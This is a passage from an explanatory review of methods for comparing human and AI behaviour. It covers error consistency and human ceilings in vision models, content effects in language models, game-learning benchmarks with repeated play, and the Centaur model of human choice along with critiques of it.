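These examples remove some reasons for calling networks unlike people, but they don't show that the two are alike, and Buckner doesn't claim that they do. People and networks may exploit different loopholes, or give poor explanations for different reasons. To establish human-likeness, researchers would need to compare which loopholes each finds and which explanations each gets wrong.

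Researchers also shouldn't equalise every condition, because some differences are part of what they are studying. Millière and Rathkopf mention a student who can't solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper. Allowing paper gives a better test of mathematical competence, but it would spoil a study of how limited memory shapes human thinking. Similarly, people may expect rectangles because they have seen shapes all their lives. That experience is part of the explanation if researchers are asking whether adults and agents now play alike, but it is a confound if they are asking whether a network could learn to play like a person.

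Missing instructions and a sheet of plexiglass are different because the experimenters introduced them. They are not part of how a model or a chimpanzee normally works. Few research questions give a reason to keep them.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

- Decide whether the study is about present behaviour, competence or the ability to learn, and which differences between the players belong to that question.
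- Report how much relevant experience each side had before the test.
- Explain the task to both sides in a form each can use, with comparable examples and feedback.
- State the same goal to both, and report what people earned for reaching it.
- Try more than one input and answer format, including one that both sides can use.
- If one side's responses helped to select the items, repeat the selection with the other side.
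- Count attempts in the same way, and compare averages with averages or best results with best results.
- Report who the people were, how many left early and how widely their answers varied.

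## Whether people and machines make the same mistakes

Even under fair test conditions, a person and a model can get the same score but make different mistakes. If each solves 80 of the same 100 puzzles, they might fail on the same 20, or the model might solve all 20 that the person fails and fail on 20 others. Comparing scores for each type of puzzle would reveal some of these differences, but the two could still fail on different puzzles of the same type.

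In 1964, the psychologist David Green argued that models of perception should predict how people respond to individual stimuli, not just their average responses. He expected accuracy to become a poor way of comparing models as they improved. In *Beyond accuracy* (2020), Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann applied this idea to people and neural networks with a measure called error consistency.

### Agreement beyond chance

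Two observers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. High accuracy produces a lot of agreement by itself. As Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, two observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on at least 90% of items, even if they never get the same item wrong.

Error consistency corrects for this. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is

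c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

With c_obs for the agreement that researchers observe, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

A value of 1 means the observers agree on every item, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means they agree less often than chance predicts. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for agreement between two raters, applied here to whether each answer is right or wrong.

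In this invented example, a model is right on 90 of 100 items and a person on 80.

| | Observed items | Items expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 72 |
| Only the model right | 15 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 5 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 2 |

Observed agreement is 0.80 and chance agreement is 0.74, so κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23.

This pair could never reach a κ of 1, because the model makes only 10 errors and the person makes 20. Even if the person also got all 10 of the model's errors wrong, their results would still differ on the person's other 10. Observed agreement therefore can't exceed 0.90, which caps κ at 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62.

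Like matching clicks in the tile game, matching errors can come from different methods. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) therefore treat consistent errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient. They are necessary only if the errors come from the strategy itself, because two people who use the same method but make random slips would have an error consistency near zero.

### The human ceiling

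People make some errors at random and differ from one another, so a model can't be expected to agree perfectly with all of them. Researchers therefore compare the model's error consistency with people to the human ceiling, the average error consistency between pairs of people on the same items.

In one of the 2020 experiments, ten people and several networks sorted pictures into 16 categories. Each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Pairs of people had an average error consistency of 0.331, well below the perfect score of 1. The average between people and ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, was 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066. The two networks had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other, but their consistency with people was only about a fifth of the ceiling set by agreement between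 people.

*A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports that its model did not capture people's errors in comparing pairs of rotated shapes. However, different groups of people agreed only weakly about which pairs they got wrong, which sets a very low ceiling on how closely any model could match them.

A model can score above the human ceiling. Suppose half of a set of pictures are easy, so that 90% of people recognise each one, and half are hard, so that only 30% do. If people's errors are otherwise unrelated, the human ceiling is 0.375. A model that recognises every easy picture and no hard ones has an error consistency of 0.60 with the average person. It exceeds the ceiling because, unlike people, it makes no random errors.

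The ceiling also changes with difficulty. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distorted pictures by how much each distortion lowered people's accuracy. They left out distortions so severe that people were guessing, because people's errors then had almost nothing in common. They divided each model's agreement with people by people's agreement with one another. Convolutional networks were more human-like than vision transformers on moderately difficult pictures, but less human-like on very difficult ones. No model came close to the human ceiling overall.

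### Agreement on the wrong answer

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers were given. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a model mistakes it for a truck, the formula counts this as agreement. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called misclassification agreement, which compares the wrong answers two observers give to the same items.

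The two measures can give different results. Xu and colleagues found that when pictures had very low contrast, people agreed strongly about which ones they could recognise, but much less about what the others showed. Other distortions make a picture resemble one particular wrong object, so many people make the same mistake. A model that also makes this mistake is probably responding to some of the same features as people.

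### How uncertain the measure is

Early studies often reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, calculated one by bootstrapping. They drew items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, and then recalculated κ. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval.

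The intervals are wide, at about 0.2 even with 400 items in simulations where the true value was 0.5. This is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study, which tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Klein and colleagues reanalysed that study and confirmed its main finding that people were more consistent with one another than with the models. But every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their similarity to the brain and to human behaviour, any of the top ten models could have been second in error consistency.

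The measure also depends on accuracy, even though it corrects for chance. If only one observer makes no errors, κ is always zero. If neither makes any, the formula divides zero by zero and κ is undefined. With few items, a very accurate observer may make no errors by luck, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

Klein and colleagues interpret values between these extremes by supposing that one observer copies some of the other's results, right or wrong, and produces the rest independently. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of results copied. Otherwise, the share also depends on who copies from whom. In the example with 90% and 80% accuracy, a κ of 0.23 could mean that the model copies 19% of the person's results, or that the person copies a third of the model's.

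When people are right half the time, κ equals the share of answers the model copies from them, whatever the model's accuracy. But the cap remains, because a model that is nearly always right can't copy many of their errors. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 items per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, which also keeps participants motivated. They advise against accuracy above 90%.

### Forty-five models and 80 silhouettes

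In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 vision models with people, using data from earlier experiments. Thirty of the models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions about pictures in words. The other 15 are encoders, which turn a picture into numbers, so the researchers added a simple procedure that converts the numbers into an answer.

Only one of the study's four tasks allowed a comparison between accuracy and error consistency. It used 80 black silhouettes, five for each of 16 categories such as bear, chair and truck. Ten people had classified the same silhouettes in an earlier experiment, with an average accuracy of 71.9%. They saw each one for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

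Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than these people. Four of the 34 reached the human ceiling of 0.489, and the other 30 had a median of 78% of the ceiling. The next table shows the four and some of the others. Its last two columns show how often each model agreed with people about which of three colours, or three objects, was the odd one out.

| | Silhouette accuracy | Error consistency | Colour agreement | Object agreement |
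|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.719 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 | 0.542 | 0.404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 | 0.450 | 0.392 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 | 0.735 | 0.562 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 | 0.767 | 0.538 |
| CLIP-B/32 | 0.750 | 0.453 | 0.508 | 0.498 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | 0.838 | 0.365 | 0.517 | 0.456 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 | 0.350 | 0.412 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.762 | 0.218 | 0.475 | 0.296 |

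Accuracy was a poor guide to human-likeness. ViT-B/16 and GPT-5.5 were equally accurate, but GPT-5.5's error consistency with people was more than twice as high. SigLIP was more accurate than CLIP, but its errors were less like people's. The cap on κ doesn't explain SigLIP's low value, because a model with SigLIP's accuracy could reach a κ of about 0.66 with a person of average accuracy.

Athreya and Malladi calculated the ceiling from all 45 pairs of observers, whose error consistency ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. But they compared each model with the share of the ten people who recognised each silhouette. Matching a group average might be easier than matching one person, so they also compared each person with the average of the other nine. The mean was 0.487, almost the same as the ceiling, and the highest value was 0.616, so even Claude Opus 4.6 was within the human range.

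The researchers used 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the recommended 1,000 items. Confidence intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of items, so an interval 0.2 wide with 400 items would be about 0.45 wide with 80. Comparing a model with ten people instead of one removes some of this noise, but the result still depends on which silhouettes were used, and a different set could easily change the number of models at the ceiling. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling, so the evidence supports the claim that it matches people but not that it outperforms them.

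The rankings also changed from task to task. The correlation between models' ranks on any two of the four tasks was between 0.15 and 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes, but on the object task they agreed with people hardly more often than the 39% a model would get by always choosing the same position. A model that shares people's difficulties with silhouettes may therefore group objects very differently from people.

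### When models stop making mistakes

The maximum possible error consistency between a model and people falls as the model's accuracy rises above theirs. The table covers the case where people are right on 80% of items and also make every error the model makes.

| Model's accuracy | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A model that improves from 90% to 99% accuracy will seem less human-like, even if people also make all of its remaining errors, because it now succeeds where they fail. Its behaviour has moved away from people's, but the lower similarity score doesn't show that it has adopted a different method.

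Models had become too good at older tests, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) made a harder one, *LAION-C*, with six unusual image distortions. One rebuilds each picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The researchers tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people, but error consistency between models and people ranged only from 0 to about 0.4, much as it had with older models in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the models use different strategies from people to succeed. However, where a model is far more accurate than people on a distortion, the gap in accuracy limits how high error consistency can be, which could account for part of the low agreement.

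Another response is to use a measure that doesn't require errors. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) describes a game in which people mark the parts of a picture that are most useful for recognising the object. The researchers compared these marks with the parts that most influenced each network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half the variation in people's marks, and more accurate networks matched less well. This comparison works even when people and networks name every object correctly. But people choose the marks deliberately, so the marks may not show everything that people's vision relies on.

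### Error consistency and control distributions

Error consistency shows whether the same items are hard for people and a model, but not why. Control distributions test one possible cause, such as the absence of a rule, but comparing averages can miss differences between individual items.

Two invented agents illustrate this. People solve 90% of structured puzzles and 50% of control puzzles. Agent E solves 50% of structured puzzles and 90% of control puzzles, while Agent F has the same percentages as people. Within each set of puzzles, both agents' errors are unrelated to people's.

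| | Agent E | Agent F |
|---|---|---|
| Easier set for people | Structured | Structured |
| Easier set for the agent | Control | Structured |
| κ within each set | 0 | 0 |
| κ with both sets combined | −0.19 | 0.19 |

Comparing averages shows a crossover for Agent E but no difference between Agent F and people, even though F's errors are unrelated to people's. Error consistency (κ) within each set of puzzles shows this, but doesn't distinguish the two agents. Calculating κ across the combined sets does distinguish them, but F then seems to share some of people's errors only because both do worse on the control puzzles. Researchers should therefore calculate κ for each set separately and report it alongside the averages.

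The methods also have different confounds. Some items, such as tile boards with widely scattered red tiles, are hard for almost any player, which can raise error consistency between players who use different strategies. A well-matched control keeps such features equal across the two sets. But a control made by a neural network may suit other networks, which can distort the comparison between sets, though not the comparison of people's and agents' errors on structured boards alone.

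Kumar and colleagues could have used both methods in the 2020 tile experiment, because people and agents played the same 24 boards from each distribution. Players finish every board, so there are no right or wrong answers to compare, but researchers could correlate people's average number of wrong tiles on each board with the agents' average. They could estimate a human ceiling by correlating the board averages of one half of the participants with those of the other half. With only 24 boards per distribution, the estimates would be rough.

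Counting wrong tiles also delays the problem of disappearing errors. Even an ideal player usually has to uncover some wrong tiles to find the red ones, so it would still need more clicks on some boards than on others.

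## Language models on controlled tasks and repeated games

Kumar and colleagues trained their tile-game agents from scratch, so the agents learned only from the boards. A large language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing before anyone tests it. That writing contains people's beliefs and reasoning errors, and often the tests psychologists use to study those errors. Human-like behaviour in a language model therefore has more possible explanations than it would in a small agent.

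### Shared bias, copying and familiar tests

The Wason selection task, a card puzzle more than 50 years old, illustrates the problem. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the solver has to choose which to turn over to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7.

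A language model that correctly chooses D and 7 may have worked out the answer or memorised it from a textbook. If it chooses D and 3 instead, it may share people's bias or be repeating an error from its training data. Researchers call it contamination when the training data includes the test material.

Writing new puzzles rules out memorised answers but not a general habit learned from human text, such as accepting any argument whose conclusion sounds true. If the habit extends to puzzles the model has never seen, it is an inductive bias, however the model acquired it. But people and the model may have this bias for different reasons. A person might accept the argument to save effort, while the model might accept it because arguments in its training text usually end in true statements.

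### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

In psychology, a content effect is the influence of a problem's subject matter on logical reasoning. For example, suppose that all students read and that some readers write essays. Many people conclude that some students write essays, although the essay writers might all be non-students. If the second premise is instead that some readers are professors, people are much less likely to conclude that some students are professors, even though the argument has the same invalid form. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

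The control boards in the tile game keep the statistics but remove the rule. These paired arguments have the same logical form but differ in whether what people already know would lead them to the right answer.

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) wrote three kinds of new problems and gave them to people and language models. The current version of the paper covers models from 2022 and 2023. In the easiest task, the solver completed a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" by choosing whether seas are bigger or smaller than puddles. The second task was to judge whether arguments like the one about students are valid. The third was the Wason task, with either a realistic or an arbitrary rule.

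| Task | Content effect in people | Content effect in models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing comparisons | Not significant | Not significant |
| Judging arguments | Significant | Significant in every model |
| Wason task | Significant | Significant in Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5; borderline in PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2 |

When judging arguments, both people and models erred mainly by accepting believable conclusions. The same individual arguments also tended to be hard for both, even within a single condition. This overlap is stronger evidence of human-likeness than similar averages, though wording alone may have made some arguments hard for both.

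People and models were less alike on the Wason task. Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would find the right pair one time in six, and people did not do significantly better than that overall. The models were generally more accurate than people and showed larger content effects. People who took longer scored higher, but mostly on the realistic rules.

Studies of models' internal processing give some evidence about the cause. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports Kim and colleagues' finding that language models learn a reasoning mechanism that works regardless of content but is entangled with their world knowledge. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) explains that this mechanism handles the term shared by the two premises, and that other parts of the network interfere with it by adding information about what is believable. These findings count against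 the idea that the models only repeat remembered answers, but they don't show that belief interferes with human reasoning in the same way.

Both of those papers describe entries in a 2026 competition that treats the content effect as a fault. Its data consist of 960 arguments, balanced for validity and believability, and the score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect)).

If accuracy and the content effect are both percentages, a system with 90% accuracy and a content effect of 10 scores about 26, while one with 70% accuracy and no content effect scores 70. The competition therefore rewards systems for being less human-like in this respect.

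Newer models still show related biases. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking models to reason step by step and ignore plausibility often did not remove their bias toward plausible conclusions. In some answers, the reasoning looked logical but justified whichever conclusion sounded true.

*DERELAB* (August 2026) tested a different bias, the tendency to keep an earlier belief when new evidence contradicts it. The bias was significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B, so a model's resemblance to people can depend on how much it reasons before answering.

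### Transferring a pattern to new material

A language model has fewer chances to draw on human text when a task uses arbitrary sequences than when it uses familiar subject matter. Wu, Dayan and colleagues (2024), in *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences*, asked 112 people to memorise sequences of colours and randomly assigned them to a variable group or a control group. A variable is a slot that different items can fill. For example, if red is followed by either blue or green, and then always by yellow, a learner can treat blue and green as two values of one variable. The test required people to carry a variable over from the training sequences to later ones.

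The researchers also built a model that learns this way. It divides a sequence into the longest chunks it already knows and counts how often each chunk follows another. It joins chunks that occur together more often than expected by chance, and treats different chunks as one variable if they appear between the same neighbours. Its memory fades slightly at each step. The less predictable a sequence was for this model, the longer people took to recall it, in both training and transfer.

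Large language models available in 2024 transferred the variables less well than people did. This result resembles the tile result more than the content effects do, because an abstract pattern helped people more than it helped the machines. It may not hold for models from 2026.

*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025) compared which patterns are hard for people and for models. Twenty-five people completed sequences of icons that each followed one of eight patterns, such as ABCDDCBA, and eight models received the sequences as words. People averaged 82.7% and the three largest models scored between 75% and 81.75%, compared with 25% for guessing.

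Higher overall accuracy did not always come with a stronger correlation with people's results. Llama-3.3-70B (December 2024) was among the three most accurate models, but its accuracies on the eight patterns correlated with people's at only 0.42. Phi-4 (December 2024) solved 32% of the problems and had a correlation of 0.78. With only eight patterns, these correlations are very uncertain. The standard 95% intervals are about −0.40 to 0.87 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.17 to 0.96 for Phi-4, so the data don't establish which model's profile is closer to people's.

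The team also recorded brain activity while people looked at the sequences. For each of the 28 pairs of patterns, they measured how much people's brain responses differed between the two patterns and how much the model's internal activity did. Over the front of the head, the two sets of differences correlated at 0.61 on average, compared with 0.02 when people were resting before a trial. Pinier and colleagues conclude that people and models represent the patterns in partly similar ways, but not that they use the same reasoning mechanisms.

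These experiments don't show how a language model would play the tile game. Kumar and colleagues found the crossover in small networks trained only on boards, and it may not extend to language models. Their 2022 study gives a reason to expect a different result, since agents that learned to predict human descriptions of boards did better on the boards people expect. Language models have been trained on far more descriptions of squares, lines and symmetrical shapes than those agents were. To find out, researchers would need freshly generated structured and control boards, in a format the model can process reliably.

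### How people and agents change with practice

People's choices also change with experience, and an agent's may or may not change in a similar way. For *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (August 2026), Guo, Ju and colleagues collected 709 games from 32 people, including master's and doctoral students. After removing incomplete and invalid sessions, they had 12 players of Four in a Row, 11 of a small version of Othello, and 9 of CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat.

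Each game has a tempting but short-sighted move. In Othello, it is the move that flips the most discs at once. A computer evaluates every legal move a with a value V(a), then converts the values into shares that sum to one:

P(a) = exp(V(a) / T) / Σ exp(V(a′) / T).

The sum covers all legal moves a′, and T controls how strongly the shares favour the best move. The first measure, Greedy Value Difference, is the average of P(a) − P(g), where a is the player's move and g is the short-sighted one. Suppose three moves have values 2, 1 and 0, and T is 1. Their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the short-sighted move has value 1, a player who chooses the best move scores about 0.42 on that turn. The second measure, Greedy Trap Avoidance, is how often the player chooses a better move than the short-sighted one, measured only in positions where the short-sighted move is clearly worse than the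 best one.

The median person improved on these measures within the first ten games. Between their first three games and their last three, all 12 Four in a Row players moved closer to the computer's best moves, and all 9 CircleCat players became better at cutting off escape routes. Ten of the 11 Othello players made better choices in critical positions, but only seven improved at keeping more moves available than their opponent. By chance alone, seven or more of 11 players would improve about 27% of the time.

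Guo and colleagues then tested four language agents that keep notes or other records of earlier games. The agents sometimes improved, but the gains were unstable and often disappeared. One agent playing CircleCat had already written that it should seal gaps shared by several escape routes, but it still let the cat reach the top edge in game 50. It then lengthened its notes by about a tenth and lost in nearly the same way in game 51.

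Better moves rarely led to wins, even for people. Between their first and last games, people's median win rate rose from 0% to 10% in Four in a Row, but stayed at 0% in Othello and at 20% in CircleCat. The agents won almost no games at any stage. Guo and colleagues describe the human data as an initial reference, because the sample is small and people varied widely. They also don't name the language model behind the agents, so the results can't be tied to a particular generation of models.

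*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in October 2026 on 20 text games written for the benchmark. The games have hidden rules that are unfamiliar or contradict common sense, to reduce the advantage of knowledge from training. In one, players earn promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Players try each game five times, or ten if it is difficult, and can use what they learned on earlier attempts.

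The researchers express each score as a percentage of the best known or estimated score. They record a player's best and average scores and two measures of improvement. Learning gain is the average score on the last few attempts minus the average on the first few, and learning slope is the rise in score per attempt along a fitted straight line. For scores of 20, 30, 50, 60 and 70, the gain is 65 − 25 = 40, using the first two and last two attempts, and the slope is 13.

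| Player | Best score | Average score | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best person on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Five best people on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All people | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people scored higher than any agent. The first row combines different people's scores, because the researchers chose the highest scorer in each game out of 21 to 30 students, whereas they averaged an agent's best scores over three runs. Choosing the best of many players also selects for luck. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than people as a whole and had more than twice their learning gain.

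The software around a model also affects its learning curve. GPT-5.6 Sol had a best score of 57.0 and a gain of 14.5 in the program the researchers used to compare models, and a best score of 74.3 and a gain of 22.2 in OpenAI's own Codex program.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly played *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based wilderness game. The models kept returning to similar decks and took about 2.1 points of damage per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

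By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more of the 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that leading models now score above the median person on average and sometimes match the best people. So the finding that AI doesn't improve at this game with practice held for the models of mid-2026 but not for the best current ones.

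The benchmark doesn't yet allow an exact comparison of how much people and models learn. Epoch AI compares a model's long run with a separate short run in which it has to score well immediately. For people, it compares the first and last two playthroughs of the same run. People knew that the early playthroughs wouldn't count, which could make their improvement look larger, although Epoch AI saw nobody play them carelessly. The human sample is also small, with 13 people remaining after two dropped out.

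### Why similar learning curves can hide different strategies

Two players can improve at the same rate while learning different things. In one of the *Learn2Play Bench* games, the player chooses dishes for a king with hidden tastes. If the menu never changes, a player who remembers that the third dish was a success does as well as one who has learned that the king dislikes salt. Once the menu changes, only the knowledge about salt still helps in choosing a dish.

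Li and colleagues tested this by comparing games that stayed the same on every attempt with games whose characters, objects or layouts changed while the rules did not. Four of the models show why the comparison matters:

| Model | Learning slope, same game each time | Learning slope, changing game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
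| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |

Sonnet 5 had the steepest curve when the game stayed the same and the shallowest when it changed, while Opus 5 showed the reverse. Some of the difference may be noise, since each slope is based on only three runs of ten attempts per game. But the records of play also suggest different strategies. In one game, Opus 5 applied what it had learned from earlier bosses to a new one, whereas Sonnet 5 tested the new boss's preferences from the beginning.

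A learning curve also depends on what researchers measure. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 puzzles from the original ARC. As people progressed, they started their answers sooner, which suggests learning, but their accuracy fell slightly. The researchers think people became used to the format without getting better at finding rules, because every puzzle had a new rule.

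A single discovery can cause a sudden improvement. GPT-6 Astra's scores at *Earthborne Rangers* rose sharply when it exploited a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Epoch AI then banned the card, although the best human player had used it too. Nobody could have learned from the scores alone that the model and the person had found the same trick.

A player can also reach a goal without understanding the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes an older Claude model that completed a level without learning rules it could use on the next one.

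Comparing actions gives more direct evidence about strategy. In the games that stayed the same, Li and colleagues measured how similar a player's actions were from one attempt to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.54 for the three best people on each game and 0.66 for agents based on Opus 5, though the researchers caution that different actions can still belong to the same strategy. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases, and agents did so in 52 of 238, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A stronger test would have people play both the changing and the unchanging games, then check whether their learning slows as much as an agent's does.

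## Predicting people, imitating people and learning as they do

Researchers call a system human-like for at least three reasons: it predicts people's choices, judges mistake its behaviour for a person's, or it has the biases that lead people to their choices.

In an invented game, a player chooses between two slot machines for 50 turns, and people stay with the same machine on 80% of turns. Three programs each match people in only one of these ways:

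- The first program always forecasts that a person will repeat their last choice, and it is right 80% of the time. If it played by itself, it would press the same button 50 times, which no judge would mistake for a person.
- The second program replays the button presses of an earlier player. Judges who see only the presses can't tell it from a person. But the better machine switches sides at random between games, so the recording doesn't help to forecast the next player, and the program learns nothing from the payouts.
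- The third program likes to try the less familiar machine, as people do, but it calculates exactly and never slips. Judges would soon notice this. It is also a poor forecaster, because it gives no chance at all to a choice it would not make itself.

### Centaur's forecasts

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a model built to predict people's choices in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. The researchers further trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a set of transcripts from 160 psychological experiments covering 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. They left Llama's weights unchanged and trained small added components to predict only the parts of each transcript that recorded a person's response.

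They scored the forecasts by negative log-likelihood,

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(cᵢ),

where p(cᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the person's i-th choice, given everything earlier in the transcript. Lower scores are better, and guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69.

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the rest. Centaur's typical probability for the choice a person actually made was 64% (an average score of 0.44, where lower is better). The figure was 56% (0.58) for Llama without the extra training and 57% (0.56) for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

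The next table gives the scores on experiments that were not in the training data. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks offer different numbers of answers.

| Change from the training data | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option in a task that had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
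| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In all these tests, Centaur saw a person's real choices up to that point, so even a program that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice could score quite well. Binz and colleagues therefore also had Centaur play by itself, with its own choices added to the transcript. In a slot-machine task, it averaged 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and an equivalence test showed that the averages matched to within three points. Centaur also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

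Another of their tests resembles a control distribution. In an earlier study, people watching economic games found human players' moves easier to predict than those of an artificial player with matched statistics. In the observer's role, Centaur predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and the artificial one 35% of the time. Centaur shares this human pattern, though it could have acquired it from Llama's training text.

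### Prediction without an explanation

The cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan told The New York Times (2025) that his field's goal is understanding, not prediction. Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind, but hoped it could be a benchmark for such theories. If Centaur can predict a choice that a theory can't, the theory leaves out some regularity in people's behaviour.

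Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur could fit almost any regular data, human or not. Serious theories of memory rule out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur rules out very little, because the same training could make it reproduce that pattern too. Its good fit to human data is therefore weak evidence about why people behave as they do.

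The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues looked for human limits that Centaur lacks. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Centaur had been trained on millions of human choices but had not acquired this limit. It can look back at the whole transcript, while people have to hold the digits in memory.

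Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of a standard planning task instead of training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. The researchers warn against the "ascription fallacy", the inference from human-level results that a machine works as people do.

### Did Centaur learn a shortcut?

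Centaur might also predict well without using much of the information that people used. Xie and Zhu suggested in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that it may rely on patterns in a person's past choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. When they removed the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the choices, it beat those models on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

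The "J" test is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is designed to predict a person's choices, and the transcript showed that person repeatedly choosing other answers, so a good prediction would be that they would keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur also did significantly worse under all three conditions than with the original text, so it had been using some of what the researchers removed. Live Science asked Centaur's developers about the criticism but had received no reply by publication.

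An independent study gives a more direct answer. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. They then removed information from the transcripts and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − NLL before removal).

Here k is the number of possible answers, and ln k is the score for guessing evenly among them. If k is 2 and the score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, then R = (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44) = 0.84. The next table gives averages for eight of the models over 27 experiments.

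| What the model could read | R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words in place of stimuli and feedback, such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

The instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but the models needed a record of what people had seen and what feedback they had received, not just their past choices. The negative values mean that the models did worse than guessing, perhaps partly because they had never trained on such vague transcripts. The loss may therefore exaggerate how much they depended on the missing details. Oh and Gobet still don't regard the models as theories of cognition, but propose using them to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable at all.

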